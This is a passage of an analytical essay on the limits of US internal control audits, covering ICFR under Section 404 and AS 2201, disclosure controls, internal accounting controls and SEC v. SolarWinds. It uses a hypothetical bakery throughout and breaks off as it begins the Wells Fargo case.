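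But the accountants can only record a leak that somebody has found. If the yearly tank inspection is the only way Harrow would learn of a $5 million liability, the inspection arguably substitutes for a missing financial reporting control, and COSO's first rule would bring it into scope. Neither the SEC's definition nor AS 2201 explicitly settles this case. An auditor would have to judge how likely a large leak was and whether Harrow could have found out another way, such as from fuel records that showed a loss.

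An auditor who comes across a possible illegal act cannot ignore it, even if the controls over it are out of scope. AS 2201 refers the auditor to separate duties under the securities laws and another auditing standard. Those duties apply to what the auditor happens to discover, and they do not make the opinion on ICFR cover the company's compliance with other laws.

### How AS 2201 selects controls

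Auditors work back from the accounts to the controls, so AS 2201 does not tell them to sort a company's controls into COSO's three categories. The PCAOB says the choice of which controls to test should not depend on how the company labels them. Its examples of labels include "preventive control" and "monitoring control", but the same reasoning applies to a control that a company labels as operations or safety.

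For each important account, the auditor considers several assertions, which are the things the company implicitly claims by including a figure. Harrow's figure for ingredients implies that:

- the ingredients exist;
- the records are complete, and include the flour that arrived on the last night of the year;
- the value is right, and does not include seeds that are too old to use;
- Harrow owns the ingredients, and is not just storing them for a supplier;
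- the accounts describe them properly.

Different operating controls could be relevant to different financial statement assertions. The gatekeeper may be relevant to whether the recorded ingredients exist. Harrow's food safety staff check use-by dates to protect customers, but the results may also show which ingredients have lost their value. The auditor would include that check only if old ingredients could cause a material error and no other control adequately addressed the risk.

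Auditors often follow a single transaction from its start until it reaches the accounts. If a bakery sells bread to a supermarket, they might trace the sale from the supermarket's order through the bakery and the loading bay to the invoice. They see much of the company's operations on the way, but they are looking for points where a material misstatement could arise. The same test limits how far they look into computer systems, so a company's defences against hackers matter to the audit mainly where an intruder could affect its financial data or assets.

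The auditor then selects enough controls to address each risk. If two controls would catch the same error, the auditor normally doesn't need to test both. So Harrow's gatekeeper could be out of scope one year because a stock count covers the same risk, and in scope the next year if Harrow stops counting.

Some high-level operating controls can also be in scope. AS 2201 includes controls that monitor the results of operations in its list of company-wide controls. At Harrow, this might be a monthly meeting where executives compare each plant's sales and costs with its budget. If they would notice only a very large difference, the meeting might at most reduce the auditor's testing elsewhere. If they examine the figures closely enough to catch a material error in a particular account, the auditor may be able to rely on the meeting and test no other control for that risk.

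The audit can also extend to another company's controls. If Harrow pays a contractor to process its payroll, and the contractor's work forms part of Harrow's information system, the auditor needs evidence that the contractor's relevant controls are effective. But if Harrow owns a minority stake in a flour mill and includes a share of the mill's profit in its accounts, the auditor examines how Harrow records that share and ordinarily does not examine the mill's own controls.

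Amendments to AS 2201 that take effect on 15 December 2026 leave the definition of ICFR and the paragraphs on selecting controls unchanged. They revise the paragraph on planning the audit and add a new one at the end of the standard. They are part of a package built around a new standard for quality control within accounting firms, which the PCAOB delayed, as CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Postpones Effective Date of New Quality Control Standard by One Year* reported. PCAOB (2026) announced changes to that standard in September, partly to reduce the cost of complying with it.

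### Sorting Harrow's controls

The table below applies these rules to ten of Harrow's controls. It assumes that sales, ingredients, tax and legal claims are each large enough for an error in them to be material.

| Control | In the audit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk matches invoices to signed delivery notes | In | It prevents Harrow from recording sales that never took place |
| Plant managers compare loaves baked, invoiced and thrown away | Depends | In if the clerk's matching fails and the comparison is precise enough to catch a material error in sales |
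| Customer service staff log complaints from supermarkets | Depends | In if complaints are the main way Harrow would discover material billing errors |
| A fence and a gatekeeper protect the ingredients warehouse | Depends | Out if staff count the stock in time for each set of accounts; in if Harrow relies on running records alone |
| Managers approve the price of each loaf | Out | A price that is too low reduces profit, but the accounts can still record the sales correctly |
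| A tax specialist reviews the yearly tax calculation | In | Tax law determines the expense and the debt that Harrow must record |
| A supervisor compares new labels with the recipe | Out | Food labelling law does not determine any figure in the accounts |
| Lawyers send the accountants a quarterly list of injury claims and recalls | In | The accountants need it to record or disclose what Harrow may have to pay |
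| Safety officers inspect the guards on dough mixers | Out | A missing guard does not make the accounts wrong, and other controls deal with any resulting claims |
| The audit committee reviews senior managers' expenses and conduct | In | Dishonest senior managers could override any of the controls over the accounts |

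## Disclosure controls and internal accounting controls as separate legal duties

Two other legal duties sound much like ICFR but differ in scope. A listed company must maintain disclosure controls and procedures, which apply to everything it must disclose in its SEC filings, financial or not. It must also maintain internal accounting controls under Section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act, a provision Congress enacted after the bribery scandals of the 1970s. Lawyers still mix up these terms. For example, a law firm's summary in the National Law Review described a 2024 court ruling on internal accounting controls as a ruling on internal controls over financial reporting.

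### What disclosure controls cover

Disclosure controls and procedures are meant to ensure that a company records, processes, summarises and reports the information its SEC filings require, and does so on time. They include the channels that bring this information to senior managers early enough to decide what to disclose.

The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) notes that a quarterly report must cover legal proceedings and material changes in the company's risks, as well as financial data. Suppose Harrow Bakeries leaves sesame off a label in May and four customers go to hospital. The plant's quality staff know within a day. Harrow's disclosure controls are the procedures that get this news to the lawyers and the chief executive before the next filing, such as a rule that plants report every hospital case to head office. The executives can then decide whether investors need to know about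 a likely lawsuit, and whether the report's description of food safety risks is still accurate. ICFR applies only where the accountants need the facts to estimate or describe the claims in the financial statements.

Disclosure controls do not have to prevent mislabelling. Harrow could make customers ill every year and still have effective disclosure controls, as long as its managers promptly learned and reported the information that the securities rules require. COSO's test for control over operations is similarly lenient.

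### The overlap with ICFR

Many commenters on the SEC's 2002 proposals said they could not tell disclosure controls from ICFR. Some suggested that ICFR was part of disclosure controls, because a company cannot file complete reports on time without reliable accounts.

The SEC only partly agreed. Every company's disclosure controls include the parts of ICFR that provide reasonable assurance that the company records transactions as its financial statements require. But a company may leave out other parts, particularly those that safeguard assets. The SEC's example is a rule that cheques need two signatures. The rule is part of ICFR because it protects the company's cash, but the company could decide to exclude it from its disclosure controls.

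The two sets of controls therefore overlap, but neither contains the other. Harrow's matching of invoices to delivery notes belongs to both, while a two-signature rule might belong only to ICFR. A plant manager's duty to tell head office about a failed food inspection would belong only to the disclosure controls if the failure had no effect on the financial statements.

### Quarterly evaluation and the officers' certificates

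Management must evaluate disclosure controls as of the end of every quarter, and the company must publish the chief executive's and chief financial officer's conclusions about whether the controls are effective. A full evaluation of ICFR is required only once a year. The SEC had proposed quarterly evaluations, but 21 of the 25 commenters on the idea opposed them, many because of the cost. The SEC instead required a quarterly review of changes that have materially affected ICFR or are reasonably likely to.

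When management evaluates disclosure controls each quarter, it may concentrate on recent developments and known weak spots, and it does not have to use a recognised framework such as COSO's. Foreign companies that do not file quarterly reports evaluate their disclosure controls once a year.

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes the two officers personally answerable by requiring each to sign a certificate filed with every quarterly and annual report. Each officer certifies that, to their knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission. An officer who had never heard about the sesame cases could honestly sign that, so the officers must also certify that they are responsible for the disclosure controls, have had them designed to bring material information to the officers' attention, and have evaluated whether the controls work. Section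 906 requires a separate certificate, which carries criminal penalties.

The auditor's opinion under Section 404 covers ICFR, so it covers disclosure controls only where they are also part of ICFR. The officers must tell the auditor and the audit committee about significant deficiencies and material weaknesses in ICFR, but the certificate doesn't require them to report such problems in the other disclosure controls. Harrow's auditor might therefore never learn that the plants had stopped reporting failed inspections to head office.

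These evaluations may become less frequent. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with a single semiannual one. According to White & Case's *SEC proposes to allow semiannual reporting for domestic issuers*, companies that chose this option would also move their reporting on disclosure controls and their officers' certificates to the six-month schedule, which means twice a year instead of four times. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* notes that the SEC asked for comments on how often officers should certify. The change was still a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) argued that the SEC had overstated the proposal's benefits and understated its harms.

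### The four aims of internal accounting controls

Section 13(b)(2)(B) requires reasonable assurance of the 1977 Act's four aims: authorised transactions, adequate records, authorised access to assets, and regular comparison of recorded assets with actual ones. One approval or reconciliation will often serve both these aims and ICFR, but the 1977 provision requires no yearly assessment or audit. The SEC enforces it by bringing cases, and can do so even if the company's published accounts are correct.

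The provision also has no materiality threshold. The Exchange Act defines reasonable assurance as the level that would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs. Suppose a Harrow sales manager could pay a supermarket's buyer a $40,000 bribe and record it as a consulting fee. The gap in Harrow's controls might be too small to count as a material weakness in ICFR, but the SEC could still charge the company with inadequate accounting controls.

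The SEC can bring cases under this provision without showing that the accounts are wrong, so much depends on what counts as "accounting". In 2020 the oil refiner Andeavor paid $20 million to settle such a case. It had bought back $250 million of its own shares, and the SEC faulted how it had checked beforehand whether it held inside information about a possible merger. That check was largely a legal judgement, and two SEC commissioners objected that it was not an accounting control.

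### SEC v. SolarWinds

The third aim, on access to assets, raised the same problem for computer security. It clearly covers some security failures. If a hacker posing as a flour supplier tricked Harrow's clerk into paying $400,000 into the wrong account, the relevant controls would be those over payments. The SEC went further and argued that a company's computer systems and software are also assets, so controls over who can access them are accounting controls.

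The SEC applied this theory to SolarWinds, which makes network management software used by companies and government agencies. Hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to that software, and SolarWinds disclosed the attack in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its head of information security, Timothy Brown. The amended complaint, quoted in Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the Motion to Dismiss Ruling in SEC v. SolarWinds*, treated cybersecurity controls as a means of safeguarding the company's assets. It alleged that SolarWinds' source code, databases and products were among its most valuable assets, and that weak passwords and poor access controls had let outsiders reach them without management's authorisation.

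Business groups opposed this reading in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's brief to the court, *SolarWinds Amicus* (2024). They argued that Congress had specified "accounting" controls rather than all internal controls, and that the provision's history and the SEC's own guidance supported the narrower meaning.

In June 2024, while the court was still considering the case, the SEC used its theory again in a settlement with R.R. Donnelley, a printing and marketing company that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company paid about $2.1 million. Two commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They accepted that a computer system is corporate property, but argued that accounting controls concern assets that are the subject of a company's transactions, and that computers at most process those transactions.

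On 18 July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal district court in Manhattan rejected the SEC's theory. He read "accounting" as a limit on the whole provision, since the four aims refer to transactions, financial statements and recorded assets. He also held that the "history and purpose of the statute confirm" that cybersecurity controls are outside it (quoted in Morrison, 2024, *Cyber*). He wrote that the SEC's reading would let the agency regulate background checks on night guards, padlocks on storage sheds, and even safety measures at water parks, because customers' goodwill is an asset too.

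The padlocks are the weakest of these examples. Accountants had counted the physical protection of assets as accounting control since 1958, and Congress copied the aim about access from their standard. If a padlock on Harrow's flour store can be an accounting control, the SEC could fairly ask why a password on its recipe database cannot. The best answer is in the fourth aim, which depends on staff being able to compare assets with a record of them. Staff can count flour and find that some is missing, but if a hacker copies a recipe, Harrow still has it, so this comparison would not reveal the theft. The water park example is much stronger, because if goodwill counts as an asset, nearly every operating control protects an asset.

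Downes, Friedlander and Prager (2024) concluded in *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* that the ruling limited the SEC's authority to bring such charges. Their law firm had represented the business groups, but the judge's reasoning does support applying the limit to other controls unrelated to financial accounting.

The judge also dismissed a claim about disclosure controls. SolarWinds had a plan under which staff scored each security incident by severity and told senior executives about the serious ones. In 2020 staff scored two incidents too low and did not report them to the executives as they should have under the plan. The judge held that such errors did not by themselves make the system defective. He allowed one main part of the case to continue, a fraud claim alleging that the security statement on SolarWinds' website had misled investors.

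That claim never reached trial. The parties announced a settlement in principle in July 2025, but it was never finalised, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped what remained of the case with prejudice, so it cannot bring those claims again. The only condition SolarWinds and Brown accepted was giving up any claims of their own against the government over the lawsuit. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC said that the decision "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case".

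How far the internal accounting controls requirement reaches is therefore not fully settled. JD Supra's *New York Federal Court Refuses to Extend Accounting Controls Requirements* said in 2024 that the uncertainty would last until an appeals court ruled, and the dismissal ended any chance of an appeal in this case. The district court's decision does not bind other courts, but it is a fully argued ruling against the SEC's broad reading, whereas R.R. Donnelley and Andeavor settled without testing that reading in court.

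### A false statement about product safety

Suppose Harrow's annual report states that all four plants compare every new label with the recipe, but one plant stopped in March. Nobody has fallen ill, and the accounts are correct.

| Duty | Does the false statement engage it? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|
| ICFR | No, because the statement is not part of the financial statements | Management and the auditor assess ICFR, but neither needs to test the label check |
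| Disclosure controls | Yes, if the lapse is material to investors | Management evaluates them every quarter and two officers certify the report; the SEC can investigate; no auditor attests |
| Internal accounting controls | No, on the SolarWinds reading, because a label check is not a financial accounting control | The SEC could bring a case, but would have to persuade another court to read the provision more broadly |

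Harrow may not have had to mention its label checks, but once it does so in an SEC filing, it must add any material information needed to keep the filing from being misleading. Its disclosure controls should then reveal the lapse at the fourth plant.

The false statement would not prove that those controls were ineffective, because the system might still be sound if head office asked all four plants to confirm the checks before each filing and one manager lied. But if head office had never asked, Harrow would have had no process for checking whether the statement was true, and the officers would have little basis for calling the controls effective.

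PCAOB standards require the auditor to read the rest of the annual report for conflicts with the accounts, and to raise any material misstatement of fact that they notice. But the auditor doesn't have to visit the plant or test the label check, so they would probably miss this misstatement.

If Harrow made the claim only on its website, even the disclosure controls would not formally apply, because they cover only reports a company files with or submits to the SEC. The same is true of safety statements an AI developer publishes only on its own site. Securities fraud law can still apply, as it did to SolarWinds' security statement. But the SEC would generally have to show that the statement misled investors about something material and that whoever made it knew it was false or was reckless about its truth. None of these duties would require anyone outside Harrow to check the claim before it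 appeared.

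## Why operating and compliance controls were left unaudited

In 2003 the SEC gave three reasons for limiting management's assessment, and therefore the audit, to financial reporting. It read Section 404 as being about financial reporting, many commenters expected even that scope to be costly, and accountants had not traditionally tested other controls. In 1992 COSO had given four reasons for the same limit on companies' public reports on internal control. All of these reasons are practical except the SEC's first, which is legal. The hardest to answer is COSO's point that nobody had a way to measure how serious a weakness in other controls was.

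### The wording of the statute

The SEC limited its definition to controls that relate to financial reporting, and it called the statute its most important reason. The SEC was writing rules to carry out Section 404, which requires an assessment of the "internal control structure and procedures for financial reporting".

The SEC's reading of the phrase is more natural than the alternative, in which "for financial reporting" describes only the procedures and "internal control structure" stands alone. The alternative has some support, because since 1988 auditors had used "internal control structure" for policies that could serve any objective. But the 1993 bank rules used the same phrase and dealt with compliance separately, which would have been partly redundant if the "structure" already included compliance.

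This argument settles what Section 404 required, but not whether a wider audit would have been useful or whether the SEC could have asked for wider reports under its other powers. The SEC had proposed management reports on internal control in 1979 and 1988, before Section 404 existed, so it evidently thought its older powers allowed some reporting of this kind.

Some commenters made a practical case for including enterprise risk management and corporate governance in the definition, which the SEC could not refute by pointing to the statute's wording. The SEC agreed that these objectives were important, but its reply cited the statute first, then gave its two practical reasons.

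### Custom or lack of skill

The SEC's third reason was that independent accountants "traditionally have not been responsible" for testing controls outside financial reporting, or for attesting to management's assessment of them. Here the SEC cited custom, without saying that accountants would do the work badly.

Custom is a weak reason for leaving operating and compliance controls unaudited. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, most listed companies had never had to hire an auditor to attest to their financial reporting controls either, so the same argument would have counted against Section 404(b). Accountants had also created the custom themselves when they limited their duties in 1958.

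Auditors' lack of skill would be a better reason for leaving these controls unaudited, and at least one company had raised it. In a comment letter on COSO's draft framework, Kmart's director of internal audit objected to the weight the draft gave to employees' integrity and management's philosophy. He wrote that most auditors were not equipped or trained to evaluate such things (COSO, 1991).

The PCAOB has since required auditors to evaluate the integrity of senior managers at every company they examine under Section 404. Regulators therefore did not treat auditors' lack of training as a reason to exclude integrity from the audit, although the requirement does not show that auditors judge it well.

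Technical subjects are a bigger problem. Harrow Bakeries' auditor can tell whether a clerk matched an invoice to a delivery note, but probably cannot tell whether rinsing a dough mixer removes enough sesame to protect a customer with an allergy. The auditor could hire a food chemist, much as auditors already use actuaries to check pension estimates. The accountants would still know how to choose a sample, test whether staff followed a procedure and stay independent of the client. But if the main question were whether the rinsing procedure was good enough, most of the opinion would rest on the chemist's judgement, and it is not obvious why an accounting firm should sign it.

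### What the narrow audit cost

The SEC's remaining reason for keeping the narrow definition was cost. Many commenters had said that even this definition would impose substantial burdens on companies, and a wider one would presumably impose more.

Companies had made similar complaints to COSO. Georgia Power wrote in 1991 that evaluating controls completely every year, or even updating an evaluation, would be "cost prohibitive". It suggested that management simply state that it maintained a system of controls and monitored it continually. Johnston, head of internal audit at the manufacturer TRW, wrote in *Does the COSO report pass muster?* that documenting the company's accounting controls alone had taken almost three years.

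The SEC's 2003 cost estimate was fairly low. It expected management's assessment to take about 383 hours per annual report, or roughly ten weeks for one person. It put the cost, including the smaller quarterly task, at $91,000 per company and $1.24 billion in total. These figures left out the cost of the auditor's attestation, which many commenters thought might be substantial, and the SEC acknowledged that it had limited data.

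The SEC's estimate was much too low for large companies. Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of senior finance staff and one of COSO's five sponsors, surveyed 217 companies in 2005, with average revenues of about $5 billion. They spent an average of $4.36 million in the first year. About $1.3 million of that went to the auditor for the attestation, leaving about $3.1 million for the kind of work the SEC had estimated would cost $91,000. The comparison exaggerates the error, because the SEC's average included thousands of small companies and the survey measured the most expensive year. Costs later fell as companies finished documenting their controls. In 2007 the PCAOB also replaced its first standard for audits of internal control, partly to remove unnecessary work.

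The benefits are harder to measure. The SEC hoped for earlier detection of fraud, more attention to controls and greater investor confidence, but said these benefits were "not readily quantifiable". In *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that small companies exempt from the audit saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of these companies had control weaknesses that they failed to report and did not fix, and the researchers estimated that this reduced the companies' later earnings by $719 million.

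On those figures, the exemption cost the companies more than it saved them. The cost is much less certain than the savings, because audit fees are published but the researchers had to infer how many companies had unreported weaknesses. The study also covers only controls over financial reporting, so it cannot show whether auditing other controls would pay for itself.

A wider audit might well cost more per control. The SEC noted that companies' existing duty under the 1977 Act to maintain internal accounting controls would offset some of the expense of Section 404. Harrow would already have had approvals and reconciliations for its sales and cash. No general law had required a comparable system for its waste target, so the managers might have had to design and document controls before anyone could test them.

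However, a wider audit need not cover everything. With four plants, Harrow has twenty cells in the compliance column of COSO's matrix, and each could contain controls for food, labour, environmental and tax law. Auditing allergen labelling alone would involve a small part of that, and the auditor could reuse some of the work it already does on the control environment. Cost is a strong argument against auditing every objective of every company, but a much weaker one against auditing one more objective where failure would be serious.

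### Exemptions from Section 404(b)

Congress and the SEC have responded to complaints about cost mainly by exempting some companies from the audit. They have not changed the definition of ICFR since 2003. Most of the exemptions depend on a company's public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold.

| Year | Decision | Companies exempt from the auditor's attestation |
|---|---|---|
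| 2010 | Dodd-Frank Act | Generally those with a public float below $75 million |
| 2012 | JOBS Act | Newly listed companies with revenue below $1 billion, for up to five years |
| 2020 | SEC rule | Those with revenue below $100 million and a public float below $700 million |
| 2026 | SEC proposal | Those with a public float below $2 billion, or less than 60 months of reporting to the SEC |

The 2010 exemption mostly confirmed existing practice, because the SEC had repeatedly postponed the requirement for the smallest companies. The 2020 rule went further by exempting companies that had been paying for the audit. The SEC estimated each would save about $210,000 a year. Managers of exempt companies still have to assess their own controls under Section 404(a), but no outside auditor attests to the result.

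The SEC's May 2026 proposal would exempt many more companies from the attestation. Cooley's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026) explains that the proposal would replace the SEC's five overlapping categories of companies with two main ones, "large accelerated filers" and everyone else. Only large accelerated filers would need the attestation. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* reports that the public float required for that group would rise from $700 million to $2 billion. A company would also need five years of reporting to the SEC instead of one. If Harrow had been listed for ten years and had a public float of $900 million, it would need the attestation now but not under the proposal.

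According to Mondaq, the SEC estimates that its proposal would raise the share of public companies classed as non-accelerated filers, which do not need the attestation, from 64.6 to 80.8 per cent. The share that needs the audit would fall from at most 35.4 per cent to 19.2 per cent, although these would be the largest companies. Perry, Walsh and Zepralka explain in *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations* that the proposal is part of an attempt by the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, to expand the US capital markets. The SEC had not adopted the proposal by late October 2026.

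Georgiev supports simpler categories but opposes the proposal in its current form. He argues that Congress gave newly listed companies temporary relief with fixed end points, whereas the SEC would make reduced requirements the permanent default for companies below the new threshold. He also questions the SEC's authority. Congress wrote the 2010 exemption by referring to the SEC's own categories, so the SEC can exempt more companies by redefining them. Georgiev doubts that Congress meant to let the agency exempt the great majority of public companies this way, and cites the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress for agency decisions of great importance.

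These exemptions give some support to the SEC's caution in 2003. If lawmakers and regulators have found even the narrow audit too expensive for most listed companies, they would hardly have accepted a wider one for all. But the exemptions depend on a company's size, age and revenue because those are reasonable guides to how much investors could lose and how easily the company can pay for an audit. They don't reliably show how much harm a company could do to other people, since even a small bakery can sell a loaf that kills someone.

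### What investors need to know

COSO argued that investors and other outsiders rely on a company's published financial statements, so they need assurance about the controls over those statements. A public report limited to those controls would provide that assurance. COSO added that the limit "puts an appropriate fence around internal control reporting".

Some respondents replied that investors also want to know whether a company is efficient and obeys the law. They had a good point, because a company that wastes its materials earns less, and one that breaks the law may have to pay fines or close a plant. Securities regulations require companies to disclose legal proceedings and important risks in their filings, on the assumption that investors care about such things.

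COSO's argument for limiting reports to a clearly defined subject is stronger than its claim about what investors need. Financial statements are prepared under known rules, so a reader can tell what a report on the controls behind them covers. A report on controls over legal compliance would cover every law that applies to the company, and few readers could tell which ones management had checked. Georgia Power warned that a report on controls could lead people to expect that all the major controls were working on the date of the report, which it considered impossible to achieve. That expectation could be more misleading if the report covered a wider subject.

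The need for a clear boundary is a good argument against a report on everything, but it does not show that financial reporting is the only sensible subject. COSO's special-purpose definitions show how to limit a report to another subject, and one of its examples was compliance with government contracting rules. A report on Harrow's control over allergen labels would have a boundary at least as clear as one on its financial statements.

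Companies could also support COSO's broad definition without supporting broad public reports. Two manufacturers, Harsco and Armco, wrote to COSO that its definition of internal control should extend beyond financial reporting. Armco's finance chief suggested dropping the term "internal control" because people assumed it meant something financial. Both companies were discussing a tool that managers would use to assess themselves, and neither asked in its letter for an outside audit of operations.

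### The General Accounting Office's criticisms

The GAO did want more from auditors. In 1989 the GAO had recommended that the SEC require management to report publicly on internal control, and that auditors review the report and publish their findings. COSO's framework did not recommend either step. The GAO made six criticisms in October 1992, including the one about safeguarding assets. The other five were that COSO:

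- did not advocate public reporting on financial reporting controls;
- failed to encourage companies to evaluate their controls over compliance with laws and regulations;
- did not recognise how important an outside auditor could be in evaluating controls;
- gave no specific guidance on how an audit committee could be effective;
- encouraged companies to report only a limited range of deficiencies.

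The dispute mattered in practice because bank regulators were then writing the rules that took effect in 1993. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had cited COSO's report as an example of an acceptable standard. Donald Chapin, a senior GAO official, included the criticisms in a filing to the agency and wrote that COSO's message might "actually encourage management to lessen its attention to internal controls".

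COSO's chairman, Robert May, replied that the Treadway Commission had asked for a common definition and a standard of measurement, and that COSO had delivered both. He accepted that public reporting on a wide range of controls was a GAO priority, but said this was not why COSO had undertaken the project.

FEI's *The name of the GAO's game is more legislation* recounts this exchange and takes COSO's side, as expected from one of COSO's sponsors. In it, Gaylen Larson, who chaired the council that advised COSO on the project, argues that the GAO really wanted to expand the role of outside auditors. The GAO's 1989 recommendations make that plausible, but that motive is no reason to think the GAO was wrong. The article also describes the GAO as trying to push internal control into operations, but the GAO's list of criticisms mentions only laws and regulations. Outsiders set these, and an auditor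 can check compliance with them more easily than a company's efficiency.

May's reply fairly defends what COSO had set out to do, but it does not answer the complaint about compliance. COSO could have kept its common definition and still encouraged companies to evaluate their controls over compliance with important laws.

The GAO got part of what it wanted ten years later from Section 404(b), although only for financial reporting.

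### Methods for evaluating other controls

COSO's third reason was that methods for evaluating controls over operations and compliance were less developed. By 1992 auditors had been evaluating accounting controls for decades and could compare their evaluations with the errors they found in the accounts, but they had no such experience with most other controls.

Georgia Power raised one difficulty in its letter, complaining that the draft's chapter on risk assessment was almost entirely about risks to profit. Assessing such risks, it said, might just be good management and "can only be reviewed in hindsight". If Harrow's managers decide to build a fifth plant, nobody can be confident that they assessed the risk well until the plant has been open for some time, and even then a poor result may be due to bad luck.

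This objection applies mainly to business judgements. Checking whether a supervisor compared each new label with the recipe is no harder than checking whether a clerk matched each invoice to a delivery note. COSO's draft also included evaluation tools that went beyond financial reporting. An internal auditor at the electronics company Varian asked about the letters O, F and C in one of the tables, which presumably stood for operations, financial reporting and compliance.

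The argument is also partly circular, because people rarely develop methods for evaluations nobody requires. The methods for auditing ICFR improved considerably after 2003, when auditors had to use them every year. The lack of methods in 1992 was a good reason to introduce wider reports slowly, but not to rule them out permanently.

### No measure of severity

COSO's last reason was that no equivalent of a material weakness existed for operations or compliance. Set out in full, the argument is:

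1. A report that calls control effective or ineffective depends on a way to separate serious weaknesses from minor ones.
2. For financial reporting, accountants do this by asking whether a weakness could lead to a material error in the financial statements.
3. A weakness in controls over worker safety or the environment cannot sensibly be related to that kind of materiality.
4. Somebody would therefore have to develop a new threshold before companies could report on those controls in the same way.

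The third premise is true because financial materiality would treat the same injury to a worker as less serious at a larger company. Suppose a worker could lose a hand because a dough mixer is missing a guard, and the resulting claim would be $1.5 million. An error becomes material to Harrow's accounts at $2 million, so by that measure the missing guard is a minor problem. At a bakery a tenth of Harrow's size, where an error of $200,000 is material, it would be a serious one.

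A new threshold would need to specify what kind of event counts, how bad it must be and how likely. For compliance, the law already defines violations, but it usually doesn't specify how bad a violation must be before control over the whole subject has failed. The number of violations doesn't measure how serious they are. If Harrow printed the net weight in slightly too small a typeface on a million labels, it would commit a million violations but probably injure no one, while one loaf with undeclared sesame could kill a customer. A threshold for operations would be harder to set, because management chooses its own targets and could make any weakness look minor by choosing an easy one.

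Weaknesses in operating and compliance controls are also hard to add together. The PCAOB's definition of a material weakness includes a combination of deficiencies, which works because financial errors are all measured in dollars. If one deficiency could overstate Harrow's sales by $1.2 million and another by $1.1 million, the auditor can see that together they exceed $2 million. The auditor can't add a missing machine guard to a missing allergen warning unless somebody decides how many injuries of one kind equal one of the other.

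The acceptable likelihood also depends on the subject. In 1991, a manager at the Harris Technology Group wrote to COSO asking whether the public would be satisfied with "reasonable" assurance about the screening of blood for HIV or the life support systems on the space shuttle. The manager proposed "acceptable levels" of assurance instead, though without much enthusiasm for the word "acceptable", and added that a company could get virtually 100 per cent compliance with a procedure if it was willing to pay enough. The manager was right that the level should vary with the harm, although the new wording would not specify what level is acceptable.

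COSO's argument shows that there was no threshold for weaknesses in operating and compliance controls in 1992, but it doesn't show that one was impossible to create. Materiality in financial reporting also depends on judgement, and accountants made it workable through long use. Auditors of US federal grants use a threshold for weaknesses in control over compliance.

Limiting the audit to one objective makes the task much easier, because the auditor no longer has to compare different kinds of harm. But the wording of the threshold still matters a great deal. Suppose Harrow sells 100 million loaves a year, and the threshold is a reasonable possibility that even one loaf with an undeclared allergen reaches a shop. If 99.9999 per cent of its loaves have correct labels, 100 loaves a year are still mislabelled. Harrow and every other large bakery would fail every year, so the opinion would be useless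 to anyone choosing between them. If the threshold were instead a reasonable possibility that a whole production run leaves the plant with the wrong label, the auditor could distinguish a bakery that checks its labels from one that does not.

The second threshold is more useful, but it implies that control can still be effective when a few loaves a year are mislabelled, and someone has to be willing to defend that decision in public. An accountant can reasonably estimate what size of error would matter to an investor, but has no particular authority to decide how many allergic reactions are tolerable. Lawmakers, a regulator or, at the very least, people who represent the customers should decide that.

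A report could also describe every deficiency the auditor finds, without a threshold, and leave readers to judge. This would weaken COSO's first premise and partly address the GAO's complaint about limited reporting. But a list of 140 deficiencies is hard to use for readers who cannot tell which ones are dangerous, and attackers or thieves could learn from it how to get past the controls.

### Which reasons apply to other audits

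Suppose a food regulator required every large bakery to have its allergen labelling controls audited every year. The SEC's legal reason would not apply, since it concerned only the wording of Section 404. It would not matter that accountants had not traditionally done this work, because the regulator could let food safety specialists do it. COSO's argument about investors would also be much weaker, because the report would be mainly for customers and supermarkets.

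The regulator would still have to deal with the other objections. The SEC's experience suggests that the regulator should measure the cost, including the auditor's fee, at a few bakeries before relying on an estimate. It would also have to state which labels and laws the audit covered, and find auditors who understood how allergens get into bread. Some audit methods would take time to develop, but the regulator could start with the controls that are easiest to test.

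It could not put off the decision about severity in the same way. Without a threshold, one auditor might fail a bakery for a single late label check while another passed a bakery that had skipped the checks for a month, and both could call their conclusions opinions on whether control was effective.

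## What an audit limited to financial reporting controls shows about the rest of a company

Between 2011 and 2015, employees of the US bank Wells Fargo opened more than two million accounts that customers had not authorised. In each of those years, the bank's auditor, KPMG, gave a clean opinion on its internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). KPMG had known about some of the misconduct, and later explained in writing why it stood by those opinions. One case cannot show how often good financial controls coexist with misconduct elsewhere in a company, but researchers have also compared companies' ICFR with their efficiency, data breaches and workplace injuries.

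### The unauthorised accounts

Thousands of Wells Fargo employees opened accounts without customers' permission to earn credit under the bank's sales incentive scheme. In September 2016 the bank settled with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, and other authorities. The fines and restitution came to $190 million, according to American Banker's *Lawmakers target Wells Fargo auditor over fake accounts*.

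In October, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders, Mazie Hirono and Edward Markey complained in a letter to KPMG that none of its audits had "identified any concerns with illegal behavior" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Senators Question Wells Fargo's Independent Auditor KPMG*, 2016). They asked whether KPMG had known about the accounts, had assessed the bank's controls against them, and still stood by its opinions. KPMG first responded that it was "confident in our work" (CNN, 2016). Its chief executive, Lynne Doughtie, sent a full reply a month later.

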